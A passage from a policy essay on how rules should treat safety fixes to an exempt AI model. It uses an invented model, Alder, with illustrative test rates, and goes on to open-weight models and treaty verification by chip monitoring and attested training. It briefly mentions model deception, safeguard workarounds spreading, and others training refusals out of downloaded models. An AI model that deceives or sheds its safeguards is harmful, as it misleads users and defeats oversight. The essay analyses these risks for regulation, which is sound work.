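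| Plan | Regulator for the plan, developer for each change | The tests in the plan | About three months for the plan, then only the time the tests take | Developer must prove that the change fits and passes |
| Release first | Developer at first, then regulator | Notice, then independent tests | None | Developer must prove an overall reduction |

The waiting times are guesses at what a well-staffed regulator could manage.

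### One invented model and three fixes

Alder is an imaginary exempt model that its developer runs on its own servers. The developer is considering three fixes.

The first is an output filter that blocks instructions for making toxic gases. The second is refusal training that teaches Alder not to write malicious code. The developer includes thousands of harmless coding requests with good answers so that Alder doesn't also refuse ordinary programmers, and these examples make Alder better at programming. The third is an edit to the weights that removes an internal direction linked to deception but also makes Alder slightly more likely to reveal private data.

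| Test | Alder now | With the filter | With refusal training | With the internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for toxic gas instructions that succeed | 8% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Requests for malicious code that succeed | 20% | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Practice systems hacked in authorised exercises | 24% | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| Deceptive answers | 12% | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Requests for private data that succeed | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
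| Ordinary coding problems solved | 60% | 60% | 68% | 60% |

The rules give different results for everything except the filter.

| Rule | Output filter | Refusal training | Internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeps the exemption | Probably keeps it | Keeps it |
| No increase | Keeps it | Loses it, unless more tests rule out a rise in hacking | Loses it |
| Order | Keeps it, if ordered | Keeps it, if the order covers the coding material | Keeps it, if ordered |
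| Plan | Keeps it, if the plan covers filters | Loses it, if the plan limits hacking | Loses it, because no plan foresaw the method |
| Release first | Keeps it | Goes live, then probably has to come out | Keeps it |

### Why the rules disagree

The internal edit qualifies under the purpose rule, which disregards the extra leaks. It fails the no-increase rule, even though deception falls by eight percentage points and leaks rise by less than half a point. If Alder encountered 100,000 situations of each kind, the edit would prevent 8,000 deceptive answers and cause 400 leaks, or one leak for every 20 deceptions prevented. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff. But the people whose data leaked might gain nothing from the greater honesty, just as the villagers beside the Gavin plant gained little from cleaner air elsewhere.

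The release-first rule lets the edit stay because the rise is under one point. But a real law should set a separate limit for each risk, because a one-point rise is proportionally larger when the starting rate is lower. A rise from 3% to 4% means a third more leaks, while a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% would triple the success rate of weapons requests.

Refusal training divides the rules over the burden of proof. If the hacking test has 500 tasks, the measured rise of three points has a margin of error of about 5.4 points:

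1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 500 + 0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 500) ≈ 5.4 points

The true change could be anything from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 8.4. That range is too wide for a regulator to prove that hacking ability had risen or for the developer to prove that it hadn't, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. More tasks would narrow the range, but nobody can prove that a risk has not risen at all. Even if the two versions scored the same, it would take about 3,500 tasks to rule out a rise of more than two points. Running both versions on identical tasks can reduce that number, but good hacking exercises are expensive to write. A no-increase rule therefore needs a stated tolerance, or it will block most fixes that change the weights.

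A fix that fails one of these rules may still qualify if the developer changes it. The developer could have Alder itself write the answers to the harmless coding requests, so that the new training teaches Alder when to answer without teaching it much more about coding. The main reason to avoid a test based on purpose alone is that the developer would have no incentive to do this, since it could keep both the exemption and the coding gain.

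The order rule could allow all three fixes, because the regulator can knowingly accept a side effect. But the regulator has to learn of the fault first, and waiting for an order before adding each filter would be absurd. The plan rule works well for routine fixes such as filters but badly for new methods such as the internal edit.

None of the five rules would detect a side effect that appears only in someone else's system. Schnurr describes a hospital program that rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second program that uses those ratings to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the first program more accurate can make the second perform worse, even though the second is unchanged. A developer should therefore have to send its notice to business customers as well as to the regulator.

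For a model like Alder, which its developer controls completely, the release-first rule seems to be the best default. Orders can deal with developers that won't act, and plans can reduce paperwork for routine fixes.

### Urgent fixes

A three-week test is too slow when a way around Alder's safeguards is already spreading. The release-first rule covers this case. A legislature that chose a stricter rule could add a temporary exclusion that keeps the exemption intact for 14 days after any fix for an active harm. The developer would then have to qualify under the ordinary rule or withdraw the fix. The time limit would discourage developers from passing off an upgrade as a fix, because customers would lose the upgrade two weeks later.

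Developers should usually try the most easily reversed fix first, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the older version. Restoring an earlier exempt version should never count as a trigger, because a developer might otherwise keep a bad update running while its lawyers studied whether a rollback would count.

Reversing the change also brings back the original fault. If the refusal training had to be removed, Alder would go back to answering 20% of requests for malicious code. The regulator should be able to order a temporary substitute, such as a filter on code or the removal of one feature, so that it doesn't have to choose between two bad versions.

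### Models that anyone can download

The release-first rule depends on being able to take a change back, which a developer can't do after publishing a model's weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that open-weight models "cannot be contained" once released, and that others can train away their safeguards. Developers of downloadable models should therefore test changes before releasing them. The delay does less harm than it would for Alder, since many users would keep running the faulty version anyway.

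The law must also say who loses the exemption when someone modifies a model. If a stranger downloads a model and removes its refusals, ending the original developer's exemption would be unfair and achieve nothing. It makes more sense to attach the exemption to each version, so that the original stays exempt and anyone who distributes a modified version has to show that it qualifies. A hospital that added refusal training could show this with a standard set of tests, while a company that removed refusals would fail them and need a licence.

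This is hard to enforce because so many people modify models. A regulator could not examine thousands of small variants, so it would probably have to focus on widely used versions and companies that sell access to them. It should give output filters little weight here, because users can leave them out.

### Many small changes

A tolerance of one point per fix could add up to 20 points after 20 fixes. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he notes that this would add to companies' burden. The check requires a fixed version for comparison. The original assessment provides one for high-risk systems in the EU, but he points out that general-purpose systems generally don't have one. To create one for an exempt model, the law should require the developer to store the version that first received the exemption and run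 every standard test on it.

Once a model improves, officials have to choose which version to compare later changes with. If they compare with the original Alder, the developer could cut malicious coding from 20% to 6% and later let it drift back to 20%. If they compare with the best version so far, every improvement sets a stricter standard, and the developer has a reason to improve less. One compromise is a total allowance, under which each listed risk could rise by no more than one point above the original over the life of the exemption. The developer would also have to preserve any safety gain that had kept an earlier fix within the rules. The internal edit would use 0.4 points of Alder's one-point allowance for leaks.

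The exclusion also needs to limit gains in general ability. A gain of eight points on a coding test may be a harmless by-product of one safety fix, but three such fixes would raise Alder's score from 60% to 84%. A cap on the total gain since the exemption began would work much like a plantwide cap on emissions, and would leave the developer no reason to call an upgrade a safety fix.

### Trusting another country's claim

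Under a treaty, the state that claims the exclusion also controls most of the evidence. If one state retrains an exempt model and says the aim was to reduce deception, its rival cannot check the motive. The rival also cannot assume that a more honest model is harmless, because an agent that reports truthfully on its own work is more useful to an army or a weapons laboratory.

Scher and colleagues expect this kind of distrust and rely on physical evidence. Inspectors would locate specialised chips, track new ones and check whether they are running existing models or training new ones. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip in 2025, outside monitored facilities. That should catch the training of a large new model, but safety fixes are small. If each of 16 chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could complete a fix of 10^21 operations in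 less than two days:

10^21 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 156,000 seconds, or about 43 hours

Within monitored facilities, a state could offer better proof. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes "attested training", which produces cryptographic evidence that a particular set of code, data and computing power created a model. The rival could then confirm that the new training used only refusal examples. It still couldn't tell from this evidence how the examples changed the model, and inspecting the examples might require seeing material that the first state wants to keep secret. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

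A treaty should therefore ignore the purpose of a change and measure how much training it uses and what effects it has. Experts from both states could run the same tests on the old and new versions at a monitored site, with each side contributing some questions that the other has not seen. The treaty should also count the total training across successive changes. Twenty fixes of 5 × 10^21 operations would each fall below MIRI's threshold for monitoring, but together they would use 10^23 operations, ten times that threshold.

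Releasing a safety change before it is reviewed is riskier under a treaty than under national law. A national regulator can order a company to restore the old model and can inspect its servers, but a state that has agreed to reverse a change can secretly keep a copy of the new weights. Changes to filters and system prompts could still be made without notice, since they don't alter the weights. For changes to the weights, a treaty might allow immediate release only below a small annual total of training, and require joint testing before release for anything larger.

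To help convince its rival, a state could also share its safety training material. The rival could train its own model on the material and test whether deception fell and whether coding or hacking improved. The results might differ between models, and a state might have honest reasons to refuse, for instance if the material described weapons. But where the material is harmless to share, the rival gets some evidence that it has produced itself, and perhaps a safer model.
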